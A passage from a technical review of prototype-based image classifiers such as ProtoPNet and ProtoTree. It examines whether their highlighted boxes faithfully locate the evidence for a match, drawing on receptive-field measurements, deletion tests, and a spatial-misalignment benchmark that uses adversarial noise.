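Ding and colleagues measured how large a central region of the image must be to contain a given share of the influence on the central cell. For ResNet-101, a region covering 3.2% of the image contained half of the influence, and one covering 22.4% contained 99%. These figures are weaker evidence of locality than they look, because the 50 test images had been enlarged to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At that size, 3.2% is a square 183 pixels wide, which would cover two thirds of a 224-pixel photograph. Ding and colleagues also took the logarithm of the scores first, which shrinks the largest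 ones, so the percentages are not shares of the gradient itself and probably make the field look wider than it is.

The same measurement shows that the spread of influence depends heavily on the backbone. In RepLKNet-31, a network introduced in the same paper with kernels up to 31 wide, half of the influence is spread over 43.2% of the image and 99% over 98.6%. The formula predicts a wider spread for larger kernels, since σ grows almost in proportion to kernel width but only with the square root of depth. *PeLK* (2024) reports an even wider spread with kernels of 51 and more. According to *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023), influence stays concentrated around the centre in ConvNeXt, a popular network with kernels 7 wide, and long one-dimensional kernels spread it more widely.

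Wider kernels do not always produce a larger effective field, however. In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) fine-tuned three families of large-kernel networks on CUB and compared their effective fields on 100 bird photographs. All three had much larger fields than ResNet overall, but RepLKNet, with kernels of 31, often had a larger field than SLaK, with kernels of 51 or 61. SLaK builds its large kernels from a tall strip and a wide strip, and its effective field is shaped like a cross.

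*Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured the width of ResNet-50's effective receptive field on each of 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes, then averaged the widths. The width grew by a factor of 2.29, on average, from one stage to the next. Taking the patch embeddings from one stage earlier would therefore roughly halve the width of the effective field.

### Does this locality rescue the highlighted region?

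These results can be used to defend prototype explanations. Even if every pixel in the photograph can affect a patch embedding, the embedding may depend almost entirely on pixels near its own cell. The highlighted region would then be approximately right, and a mean receptive field of 100% would matter little.

Evidence of this kind predates the term. Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, replaced every 16 by 16 patch of a picture with the patches whose feature vectors were most similar, from a database of at least a million. The vectors had theoretical receptive fields 99 to 163 pixels wide, yet the tyres of a bicycle and the eyes and nose of a cat appeared in the right places. A simple classifier also recognised points such as a cat's left eye from single vectors at least as well as from SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image structure (56% against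 51% at best). So the vectors contain detailed information about the centre of their receptive field. They may also contain information about the surroundings, and ProtoPNet's distance adds up differences over all entries of the vector, whichever part of the image those differences come from.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the fields without gradients. For each unit (one entry of the vectors), they took the images that activated it most, covered part of each image with an 11-by-11-pixel patch at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the activation changed. They then centred the resulting maps on the unit's position and averaged them. In the last layer before the classifier, the theoretical field was 195 pixels wide, while the measured field averaged 72 pixels in a network trained on scenes and 70 in one trained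 on ImageNet, or about 14% of the theoretical area. Both networks had only five convolutional layers, though, and even a 70-pixel square has about 50% more area than the 57-pixel box.

For the deeper backbones that prototype networks use, the measured widths support the box much less. A 57-pixel box in the middle of a 224-pixel photograph, over the central cell, covers 6.5% of the image. By the bell curves that Kim and colleagues fitted, it would hold about 14% of the influence in ResNet-50 and 9% in ResNet-34. To hold half of the influence in ResNet-50, the box would have to be about 119 pixels wide and would cover more than a quarter of the photograph. Pixels inside the 57-pixel box do count for more than pixels outside it, but this locality is far too weak to justify the size of the box.

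The calculation also shows how weak influences add up. In ResNet-50, an average pixel outside the box has about 40% of the influence of an average pixel inside it, and there are 14 times as many outside. In an ordinary photograph, many of the outside pixels' effects have opposite signs and cancel. But when many pixels change together, as when the background is replaced, their effects may not cancel. *Deformable ConvNets v2* (2018) uses the gradient measure but notes that it "does not reflect the structured influence of full image regions".

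A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Projection gives every prototype a perfect match in the training photograph that supplied it, and at a perfect match the squared distance is at its minimum, where small changes have no effect to first order. The gradient of the similarity score is therefore zero at every pixel of that photograph, even though painting over the bird's head could destroy the match. The published measurements avoid this problem because they use the gradient of the vector's entries, but they therefore describe how the embedding responds in general, not what made it match a particular prototype.

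Averaging over photographs also hides how the field varies from one photograph to another. Kim and colleagues note that the gradient for a single photograph is sparse and depends on its content, and *Deformable Kernels* (2019) attributes part of the variation to the nonlinear steps, which open and close different paths for different inputs. One photograph's field can therefore lie to one side of the cell. For example, the influence might be a bell curve with σ = 50 pixels, centred 39 pixels to the left of the cell for half of the photographs and 39 pixels to the right for the other half. The average would be centred on the cell with a standard deviation of about 63 pixels, close to the value for ResNet-50, although no single photograph would have such a field. Each field would be more compact than the average suggests, which helps the defence, but this is outweighed by the box not showing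 where the field lies. A user sees an explanation of one photograph and cannot tell from the average profile whether its box is in the right place.

The measured backbones also don't have exactly the same weights as a trained prototype network. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object, and measured them on its test photographs, σ fell from 97 to 80 pixels for ResNet-34 and from 64 to 58 for ResNet-50. Both the weights and the photographs had changed, so it's unclear which caused the drop. With a σ of 58, the 57-pixel box would still contain only about 16% of the influence.

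Carmichael and colleagues go further and say that any attribution of importance to pixels within the receptive field is unverifiable. That is too pessimistic for the claim at issue here, because one can alter pixels and see whether the match changes. *Deformable ConvNets v2* describes one way to do this for a single photograph, by masking more and more of the image to find the smallest region that still gives nearly the same response. Deletion tests use the same idea. Applied to the similarity score, the method would find a region sufficient for the match in that photograph, which one could compare with the box. Even if the two coincided, different content outside the box might still change the score, because masking tries only one replacement for the pixels it removes.

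## Does the enlarged similarity map show where the evidence lies?

Average profiles of influence do not show whether a single explanation is right. An explanation is right only if the highest-scoring cell lies over the pixels that produced its score. Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024), in *CaBRNet, An Open-Source Library For Developing And Evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models*, identify this as one of two assumptions behind current prototype networks, namely that each vector maps in some simple way to a localised region of the image. One can build a network that breaks this assumption, or remove the highlighted pixels and see whether a trained network's similarity score falls.

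### A network that moves the evidence to the opposite corner

Carmichael and colleagues used a hypothetical backbone that transposes its output, which real backbones don't do. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, need only two ordinary convolutions. Their image is 3 by 3 pixels, with one number per pixel. Each layer has padding 1 and a single 3 by 3 kernel, with a 1 in the top left and zeros elsewhere. The first layer has stride 1 and the second has stride 2.

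A kernel like this copies the value one row above and one column to the left of its centre. Suppose the top-left pixel is 1 and the other eight are 0. In the first layer's output, the cell in row 2, column 2 copies the top-left pixel, so it is 1 and all other cells are 0. The picture has moved one row down and one column to the right. The second layer centres its kernel on rows 1 and 3 and columns 1 and 3 of that output, which gives a 2 by 2 feature map.

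| Cell of the feature map | What it copies from the first layer | Original pixel | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Row 0, column 0 (padding) | None | 0 |
| Top right | Row 0, column 2 (padding) | None | 0 |
| Bottom left | Row 2, column 0 (padding) | None | 0 |
| Bottom right | Row 2, column 2 | Row 1, column 1 | 1 |

Three of the cells are 0 for every possible image. The fourth, at the bottom right, always equals the top-left pixel.

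This becomes a prototype network if the prototype is the number 1 and similarity is computed with ProtoPNet's formula. The bottom-right cell matches perfectly and scores 9.2, while the other three have a squared distance of 1 and score 0.69. Enlarging the similarity map to 3 by 3 pixels puts the peak in the bottom-right corner. But the pixel there can take any value without changing any of the scores, while setting the top-left pixel to 0 lowers the best score to 0.69. ProtoTree's way of drawing also fails, because the cell it keeps is the one in the wrong place.

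The example is extreme. The bottom-right cell has a theoretical receptive field 5 pixels wide, centred on the bottom-right pixel, so the top-left pixel lies at the field's far corner. Of the 81 chains of kernel positions that lead from the cell back to its field, only one ends at that pixel, and the weights are chosen so that only this chain carries any signal. Larger networks could shift the evidence in the same way. If all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 had such kernels, they would move it by 90 pixels, almost three cells of the feature map.

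Training does not normally produce weights like these. Each layer of a real backbone has many kernels, with weights spread over all nine positions, and shifts in different directions largely cancel. Published measurements are consistent with this. Kim and colleagues could fit bell curves to the influence on the central cell, and in the features that Long and colleagues examined, tyres and eyes were in the correct places. The counterexample therefore proves that a convolutional architecture does not guarantee that cells correspond to pixels, but it is not evidence that trained networks scramble positions.

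Wolf and colleagues go further, claiming that standard backbones lose the locality of their features after a few layers because each cell's receptive field is then the whole image. This is wrong for VGG-16, whose fields cover 52.5% of the image on average, and even a field that covers the whole image can be concentrated around its cell. Wolf and colleagues also conclude from their attribution maps that features are "just mapped to an arbitrary position". Those maps use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the distance to the prototype among the pixels, and they spread over much of the picture. This suggests that the prototype draws on a large area, but not that its position is arbitrary.

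### Which axioms the map breaks

The counterexample is part of a larger argument in which Wolf and colleagues call an attribution map faithful only if it satisfies six axioms collected from earlier work. They find that ProtoPNet's map violates three of them.

| Axiom | What it requires | Why the enlarged map breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | A pixel that cannot affect the output gets a value of zero | In the counterexample, the map gives its highest value to such a pixel |
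| Completeness | The values add up to the difference in output between two inputs | The score comes from one cell, but the map contains the values of all cells |
| Sensitivity | A pixel whose change alters the output gets a value other than zero | The cut at the 95th percentile removes pixels that may have had an effect |

These violations are not equally serious. Only the violation of the dummy axiom bears on whether the box is in the right place. Any map cropped to its top 5% violates sensitivity, even a map of exact Shapley values. Completeness concerns the sum of the map's values, so one could satisfy it by multiplying the enlarged map by a constant, which would not change the pixels it points to.

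They add that ProtoPNet's logarithm breaks a fourth axiom, linearity, because the class score is no longer a weighted sum of distances. This matters less for the original ProtoPNet, which enlarges each prototype's map of logarithmic scores, because the class score is an exact weighted sum of the highest score in each map.

The dummy axiom can also fail without unusual kernels, because ProtoPNet uses only the best cell but its heat map colours the others as well. A related fault occurs in Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights the channels of a feature map by their importance to a class, adds them up and enlarges the result. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a variant of VGG-16 whose classifier could not use the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the feature map. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Grad-CAM highlighted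 parts of the image that could not affect the prediction, because it applies one weight to a whole channel, including the rows the classifier ignores.

The same network shows how poorly cells correspond to squares of the image. The classifier gets no information from the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image. If each row of the map represented only the 16 rows of pixels under it, the classifier would miss the bottom 144 rows, but the receptive fields of the upper cells extend further down. The receptive-field formula also gives 54 rows, because the field of the fifth row ends at pixel 169 and pixels 170 to 223 lie outside it.

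### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested how often the map misses the evidence in trained prototype networks. They used a *deletion test*, which removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the similarity score falls. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the score should fall sharply.

They trained one ProtoTree on the CUB birds and another on Stanford Cars, which has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. They also trained ProtoPNets on the same cars and on bird photographs cropped to the bird. These models all used ResNet50 as the backbone, and an additional ProtoPNet for the cropped birds used VGG19. Accuracy was about 83% for the ProtoTrees and 71% to 75% for the ProtoPNets. The images were 224 by 224 pixels.

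For each image and prototype, the test goes as follows:

1. Find the cell with the highest similarity and record its score.
2. Rank all pixels with the map under test.
3. Paint the top 0.1% of pixels black (about 50 pixels), run the network again and read the score of the same cell, even if another cell now matches better.
4. Repeat in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image, each time dividing the new score by the original one.

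The area under the resulting curve summarises the result. On the scale used by Xu-Darme and colleagues, 200 means that the deletions had no effect, and 100 means that on average half of the score remained. They compared the enlarged map with relevance propagation, which traces the similarity score back through the layers to the pixels, and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and is multiplied here by the pixel values. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of the study, also reports the result for random maps, converted here to the same scale. The number before each slash is for the training images that supplied the prototypes, and the number after it is for matching patches in test images.

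| Model and photographs | Random map | Enlarged map | Relevance propagation | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19, cropped birds | 154 / 188 | 82 / 148 | 77 / 139 | 74 / 136 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cropped birds | 154 / 186 | 78 / 142 | 62 / 121 | 74 / 132 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cars | 120 / 188 | 91 / 176 | 61 / 136 | 68 / 141 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, birds | 198 / 196 | 196 / 190 | 153 / 130 | 181 / 164 |
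| ProtoTree, ResNet50, cars | 198 / 194 | 192 / 181 | 150 / 142 | 175 / 168 |

The enlarged map did worse than both alternatives in every row. For ProtoTree on birds, it was hardly better than chance. Blackening its highest-ranked pixels left an average of 98% of the score on prototypes and 95% on test patches.

For ProtoPNet the result is milder. On the cropped birds with ResNet50, the enlarged map covered about four fifths of the distance from the random map to relevance propagation for prototypes, and two thirds for test patches. On cars it covered half for prototypes and a quarter for test patches. So the enlarged map contains some information about location in these networks, but less than tracing the score through the backbone provides.

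The enlarged map's poor result may be due to its shape and size as much as its position. Two per cent of the image is about 1,000 pixels, the area of a single 32 by 32 cell. By the bell curve that Kim and colleagues fitted for ResNet-50, a square of that size over the central cell holds only about 4% of the influence. If a trained ProtoTree spreads its influence in the same way, blackening the square would have little effect even if the map were centred perfectly. Relevance propagation can select the most influential pixels anywhere in the receptive field, while the enlarged map highlights one compact blob. The consequence for the user is the same either way, because the box marks that blob as what matched.

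### Why the scores of the two models are hard to compare

ProtoTree's map scores far worse than ProtoPNet's on cars (192 versus 91), but much of this gap probably comes from their different similarity formulas. A prototype matches its own training image perfectly, and ProtoPNet's logarithm is steepest at a perfect match. Raising the squared distance from 0 to 0.1 reduces ProtoPNet's similarity score to 26% of its maximum and ProtoTree's to 73%.

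Test patches start from an imperfect match, where the logarithm is flatter, so raising the squared distance by 0.1, from 0.16 to 0.26, leaves ProtoPNet with 80% of its score. Consistent with this, the two models' enlarged maps score almost the same on the test patches of cars, 176 and 181. The results for random maps also fit this explanation. Blackening random pixels reduced the score of ProtoPNet's car prototypes to 60% on average, but ProtoTree's only to 99%.

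Wolf and colleagues ran a similar removal test on ProtoPNet without the logarithm. They took the training image of each prototype, removed pixels in the order given by a map, and recorded how far the squared distance moved from zero. For birds, the enlarged map scored −0.0004 and their Shapley-based map −3.7, where a more negative number means a larger effect. The gap was more than a thousandfold in every experiment, including those on dogs and chest X-rays.

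That is a much larger gap than the one between 78 and 62 in the table above, probably in part because the two tests use different measures. With ProtoPNet's logarithm, a squared distance of only 0.001 lowers the score from 9.2 to 6.8, so a deletion that barely moves the vector can change the score substantially. Without the logarithm, the same deletion has almost no effect on the score. Both tests rank the enlarged map last, but whether it appears a quarter worse or a thousand times worse depends partly on the test.

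### Does the classifier look at the background?

If a misplaced box lies on a branch or a patch of sky, the user may wrongly conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise backgrounds. Xu-Darme and colleagues used the bird outlines that come with CUB to check whether the maps fell on the bird. They took the highest-scoring 2% of pixels in each map and counted the map as missing the bird if less than 5% of those pixels lay inside the outline.

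| Map | ProtoTree, ResNet50 | ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | ProtoPNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged map | 35.4% / 51.9% | 2.0% / 8.8% | 15.4% / 23.3% |
| Relevance propagation | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.3% / 8.0% | 10.0% / 16.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 8.7% / 14.5% | 1.0% / 6.1% | 11.4% / 19.9% |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes and half of its test patches seemed to miss the bird when located with the enlarged map. With relevance propagation, 0.5% of each did, which amounts to one prototype. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that the usual enlarged map creates a false impression of bias. In one of their examples, a ProtoTree appears from the boxes to be comparing tree branches, but relevance propagation shows that the bird also contributes. The green leaf in Nauta and colleagues' tree may be another such case.

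The figure of 0.5% overstates the case for the classifier, however, because a scattered map easily meets the criterion. If a bird fills 10% of a photograph, about 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen pixels will fall on the bird, twice the number required, while a compact blob of 1,000 pixels can easily miss it. Scatter can't fully explain the low figure, since SmoothGrad's maps missed the bird more often, and the deletion test gives independent evidence that the pixels found by relevance propagation matter. Still, a map can pass with 95% of its pixels on the background. If one trusts relevance propagation, the result rules out that most of ProtoTree's prototypes ignore the bird, but they may also use the background.

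Some of the apparent bias also remains under relevance propagation. With VGG19, this method still placed 10.0% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 16.6% of its test patches off the bird, even though the photographs were cropped. Schlinge and colleagues, who adopted relevance propagation because of this study, also found much of the highlighted area on the background. The share was largest for ProtoPool, a variant in which several classes can share a prototype.

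Imprecise drawing can also hide a real bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work by Gautam and colleagues in which ProtoPNet's drawing hid the network's use of an image artefact to recognise a class. They also name four other prototype models, including ProtoPool, that inherit ProtoPNet's code. These models draw their regions in the same way and may therefore have the same problem.

### How much of the image does a match depend on?

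Xu-Darme and colleagues also used the deletion curve to estimate the size of the effective receptive field. They extended the test to 10% of the image, ranked the pixels by relevance propagation, and noted when the average prototype score fell below 20% of its original value. For ProtoPNet with ResNet50, this happened before 2% of the image was deleted. For ProtoPNet with VGG19 and for ProtoTree, it took about 7%.

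VGG19 depends on a larger area of the image than ResNet-50, which is surprising because VGG19's receptive fields are smaller. Its theoretical receptive field is 268 pixels wide, against 427 for ResNet-50, and its fields cover 70% of the image on average, against nearly 99%. Xu-Darme and colleagues take the result as a sign that prototype networks are sensitive to the choice of backbone. But the two bird models were also pretrained on different data, ResNet-50 on photographs of plants and animals and VGG19 on ImageNet, so the architecture may not be the cause.

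The contrast between 2% and 7% is also less sharp than it looks. Over the first 2% of deletions, the prototypes kept on average 39% of their score with VGG19 and 31% with ResNet50. Both curves drop steeply at the start, but VGG19's then falls slowly to the 20% line. ProtoTree crosses that line at about the same place, but its score falls more slowly at first, keeping 77% over the first 2%.

The 20% threshold is stricter for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's score falls to 20% of its perfect-match value at a squared distance of about 0.19, while ProtoTree's needs about 2.6, or 1.6 with the formula that Xu-Darme and colleagues print. They suggest that ProtoTree attends less to small details because it shares its prototypes among all classes, but the stricter threshold could produce the same difference between the models even if their receptive fields were the same. Their supplementary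 material also compares ProtoTree's prototypes with each other, which avoids the difference in thresholds. The area needed to reach the threshold varied widely, and they saw no link between this area and a prototype's depth in the tree, so the later forks don't seem to examine finer details.

Above all, these percentages count pixels, not how far apart they lie. The pixels that relevance propagation selects may be scattered over the whole bird, even though 2% of the image would fit into a 32-pixel square and 7% into a 59-pixel square, about the size of ProtoPNet's box. A match that collapses after 1,000 scattered pixels turn black can still depend on a region 119 pixels wide, which by the earlier estimate held half of the influence in ResNet-50. The small percentages are therefore not evidence that a small box contains what the match depends on.

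### What a deletion score depends on

Painting a pixel black removes its information but can also add a strong new pattern, such as a black speck on a pale breast, and the backbone responds to it. The network was probably not trained on photographs with hundreds of such specks, so its score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the evidence is gone. Xu-Darme and colleagues limited the main test to 2% of the image for this reason, but their estimates of size go up to 10%.

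Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the replacement colour matters by running deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. None of the usual choices, including black, the mean colour, noise and shuffled pixels, both removed the information and kept the image natural for the network. The results do support stopping the test early, because about 80% of a typical deletion score came from the first steps, when the images still resembled ordinary ones.

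Replacing pixels with black may also have favoured the methods that won the comparison. Take a classifier that computes 2a + b from two pixels, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Setting a to 0 lowers the output by 0.2 and setting b to 0 lowers it by 0.9, so the best ranking orders pixels by weight times value and puts b first. If the test adds random noise instead, only the weights matter, so a should come first. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, the gradient multiplied by the input is among the optimal methods when the replacement is zero, while noise favours the plain gradient. Xu-Darme and colleagues multiplied SmoothGrad by the input, and they note that some forms of relevance propagation are equivalent to the gradient times the input in networks like these. Deep networks are not linear, so the proof doesn't refute the comparison, but it is a reason to repeat the test with other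 replacements.

Like the choice of replacement, the way the image is divided into regions and the order in which they are removed can change a deletion score. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, therefore regards such tests as complementary evidence rather than a definitive measure.

On the cropped birds, relevance propagation has only a small advantage over the enlarged map. For ProtoPNet with VGG19, the test patches scored 148 with the enlarged map and 139 with relevance propagation, while individual patches varied with a standard deviation of 38. The average difference may be real, but it is a poor guide to any single explanation. Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the cropping, because even a badly placed region will probably land on the bird when it fills most of the picture. The strongest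 evidence against the enlarged map therefore comes from uncropped photographs, where the map does clearly worse than relevance propagation on both models. Using a replacement colour other than black would have to change the scores a great deal to reverse that result.

Even a perfect deletion score would show only that the highlighted pixels matter, and the pixels outside them might matter too. In their later software library, Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore pair the usual test with a "dual perturbation", which alters everything except the highest-ranked pixels and measures how much the similarity drops.

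## Can pixels outside the highlighted region change the match?

Deletion tests remove the highlighted pixels and keep the rest of the photograph. Users take the box to contain everything that matched the prototype, and the reverse experiment, which alters only the pixels outside the box, tests this more directly. If users are right, the match should not change.

Sacha and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in 2023. They call the fault *spatial misalignment*. For one photograph and one prototype, they define it as the most that altering pixels outside the highlighted region can change the similarity map. Nobody can try every alteration, so the benchmark searches for one that changes the map a lot.

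### Searching for a damaging alteration

For each test photograph, the benchmark goes through these steps:

1. Find the prototype with the highest score and enlarge its similarity map to the size of the image.
2. Draw the smallest box that contains all values above the 90th percentile.
3. Compute the gradient of the prototype's score for every pixel outside the box, and change each of these pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score.
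4. Repeat this for 40 rounds, with a change of at most 0.01 per round and 0.4 in total.
5. Run the altered photograph through the network and compare the results with the original ones.

The third and fourth steps are projected gradient descent, a standard way to make *adversarial examples*, images with small changes crafted to mislead a network. How visible the changes are depends on the scale of the pixel values. If the limit of 0.4 applies to each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, it equals 102 of the 255 brightness levels, a change anyone would notice. If the images are standardised first, as is usual with ImageNet backbones, the limit equals about 23 levels.

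Four measures summarise the effect of altering the photograph. One of them, *prototypical part location change* (PLC), compares the original box with the box the same procedure draws on the altered photograph. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the area the two boxes share to the total area they cover. If a box of 70 by 70 pixels moves 10 pixels to the right, the two boxes share 60 × 70 = 4,200 pixels and together cover 80 × 70 = 5,600, so the PLC is 1 − 0.75, or 25%.

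*Prototypical part activation change* (PAC) is the fall in the prototype's highest score, as a share of the original score. If the squared distance between the prototype and the best patch embedding rises from 0.1 to 0.2, ProtoPNet's score falls from 2.40 to 1.79, so the PAC is 25%.

*Prototypical part rank change* (PRC) is how much the alteration increases the number of prototypes of other species that outscore the tested prototype. The last measure is the fall in the network's accuracy, in percentage points.

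PLC and PAC need to be read together, because PAC uses the highest score anywhere in the map. If the noise lowers the original cell from 2.40 to 1.00 but another cell scores 2.20, the PAC is only 8%, even though the match that the box pointed to has lost 58% of its score. The box can also move while the best cell keeps its score, because the box surrounds the highest-scoring tenth of the enlarged map and other cells may have changed.

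### Results for networks with ordinary training

Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and TesNet on the CUB bird dataset. TesNet scores a match by projecting the patch embedding onto the prototype vector. The table gives averages over three training runs, before the special training that Sacha and colleagues propose as a fix.

| Network | Backbone | PLC (%) | PAC (%) | PRC | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
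|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-34 | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoPNet | VGG-16 | 17.9 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| TesNet | VGG-16 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

(For ProtoPNet with VGG-16, the paper prints an accuracy change of 4.8 points, but the two accuracies beside it differ by 6.1.)

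Pixels outside the box can change the match in all of these networks. Changing only those pixels lowered the score of ProtoPNet's best prototype by almost a quarter on average. On photographs of cars, the score fell by 28.4%, and accuracy fell from 88.1% to 78.1%.

The PLC figures are harder to interpret because different kinds of movement can give the same average. A 71-pixel box that moved 10 pixels sideways on every photograph would give about 24%. So would a box that moved a whole cell, or 32 pixels, on two photographs in five and stayed in place on the others. Most users could tolerate the first error, but a 32-pixel shift can move the box from the head to the breast.

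The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about the box than they seem. If the box covers only the head, the noise can still alter the wings, belly and tail, which other prototypes may correctly match. The class score could therefore fall even if every prototype depended only on the pixels in its own box.

There is a good case that ProtoTree's explanations are the most vulnerable, although Sacha and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet's are, by every measure except PLC. ProtoTree lost the most accuracy, 12.1 points, and its PRC of 12.7 is worse than it looks. If the trees in the benchmark had about 202 prototypes, like the original, the tested prototype fell behind about 6% of them, compared with less than 1% of ProtoPNet's 2,000.

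### The same disturbance on different scales

As in the deletion tests, the result depends on how each network turns distances into scores. This is partly why ProtoTree can have a low PAC and still lose so much accuracy. Suppose the noise increases the squared distance between a patch embedding and its prototype from 0.1 to 0.2 in three networks. For TesNet, assume that both vectors have length 1, so the projection equals 1 minus half the squared distance.

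| Network | Similarity | Score at 0.1 | Score at 0.2 | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)) | 2.40 | 1.79 | 25% |
| ProtoTree | exp(−d) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 12% |
| TesNet | projection | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5% |

The patch embedding moves the same distance in both cases, yet ProtoPNet's PAC is five times TesNet's. In the benchmark, ProtoPNet's PAC was seven times TesNet's, so the difference in formulas alone could account for most of the gap.

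To find out why TesNet did so well, Sacha and colleagues retrained it without the two loss terms that distinguish its training from ProtoPNet's. Its PAC fell from 3.4% to 1.6%. They infer that the similarity function is mainly responsible and treat this as a strength of TesNet. But the low PAC may only reflect a flatter similarity scale. The two models' losses of accuracy, which don't depend on the scale in this way, are much closer together, at 5.8 points for TesNet and 8.2 for ProtoPNet.

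Some newer networks use a softmax, which converts the scores of all prototypes at a cell into shares that add up to 1. A prototype that leads a single rival by 10 points before the softmax gets a share of 0.99995. If noise halves its lead to 5 points, the share is still 0.993, so the PAC is only 0.7%.

Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, report a case in which PAC misses nearly all of the damage. They list a network called InfoDisent with a PAC of 0.11% and a PLC of 0.37%, close to perfect on both. Its accuracy nevertheless fell from 83.66% to 67.21%, more than that of any network in the table above. The tested prototype also fell behind 13.66 more prototypes of other classes, on average. Since its own score hardly moved, these others must have risen, or must have been almost level with it from the start. A low PAC is therefore no evidence that the pixels outside the box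 are harmless to the decision. (In the same comparison, the row for ProtoTree repeats ProtoPNet's figures in every column but PLC, apparently by mistake.)

### Is the narrower receptive field of VGG-16 the reason?

ProtoPNet's PAC dropped from 23.7% to 7.0% when VGG-16 replaced ResNet-34. Sacha and colleagues say the likely reason is VGG's narrower receptive field. Both the theoretical and effective fields fit this explanation. The theoretical field covers 52.5% of the image on average in VGG-16 and all of it in ResNet-34. For the effective field, if the kernels were uniform, about 64% of the influence on the central cell would come from inside a 71-pixel box over it in VGG-16, compared with only 17% in ResNet-34.

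ProtoPNet's logarithm could instead explain the difference between the two backbones, because the same disturbance lowers the score by a larger percentage when the match is closer to begin with. Increasing the squared distance by 0.05 lowers the score by 21% if the distance starts at 0.05, but by only 6% if it starts at 0.5. This gap is nearly as large as the difference between the backbones, and it arises without any change in the receptive field.

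TesNet's results are evidence against this alternative. Its similarity function has no logarithm, yet its PAC also fell, from 3.4% to 1.0%. So the backbone itself probably matters, but it is less certain that the receptive field is the reason, because ResNet-34 is also much deeper than VGG-16 and has shortcuts. The other measures are mixed too. TesNet's PLC barely changed, and it lost slightly more accuracy with VGG-16 than with ResNet-34.

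In later results, PAC doesn't track the width of the receptive field. Janusz and colleagues measured a PAC of 6.80% for their own network with a convolutional backbone and 0.07% with a vision transformer, in which every part of the image can affect every patch embedding. They attribute the lower figure to the transformer's global attention, which they consider more stable than the local fields of a convolutional network. Sacha and colleagues suppose nearly the opposite. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) also reports a low PAC, 2.92%, for a transformer. The theoretical receptive field strictly limits which pixels can affect the match, but within that limit the learned weights and the similarity function seem to matter at least as much as the field's width. A cleaner test would shrink the receptive field of a single backbone and change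 nothing else.

### Ordinary context or crafted noise?

The benchmark shows how pixels outside the box can affect a match, but crafted noise is a poor guide to how much they affect it in an ordinary photograph.

Suppose the box covers 71 by 71 pixels, leaving about 45,000 pixels, or 135,000 colour values, outside it. Suppose also that each value has the same tiny effect on the score. Random noise raises the score at some values and lowers it at others, so most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about √135,000, or 370, times a single effect. The gradient gives the sign of every effect, so crafted noise can make all 135,000 move the score in the same direction. In a linear network, crafted noise would therefore change the score about 370 times as much as random noise of the same strength. Real networks aren't linear, but a high PAC can still come from influences too weak to matter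 to a user looking at unaltered photographs.

The benchmark can also underestimate spatial misalignment. Misalignment is defined as a maximum, but a gradient search finds only one damaging alteration near the original photograph, so it gives a lower bound. Replacing the forest behind a bird with open sea would exceed the limit on each pixel, but it might change the match more than any noise within that limit. The search can also stall if a softmax score is very close to 1, because the computer may round the gradient to zero and leave the search no direction to follow. A network could then get a good PAC while depending just as much on the surroundings.

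One way to tell whether the network uses context or is just fragile would be to put the same amount of crafted noise inside the box and compare the effects. The benchmark doesn't include this test, but an earlier study suggests that noise inside the box would also disrupt the match.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that a prototype explanation makes sense to people only if image patches that the network treats as similar also look similar to humans, and vice versa. They tested both directions on ProtoPNet.

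The first experiment, "Head on Stomach", used a correctly classified image of a bird and a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible place, such as the head. Noise was then added to the image to raise the prototype's similarity at another place and lower it at the original one. The noise changed no colour value by more than 8 of 255 levels, too little for a person to see. With this noise, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, often with a higher score than before, and still classified the species correctly.

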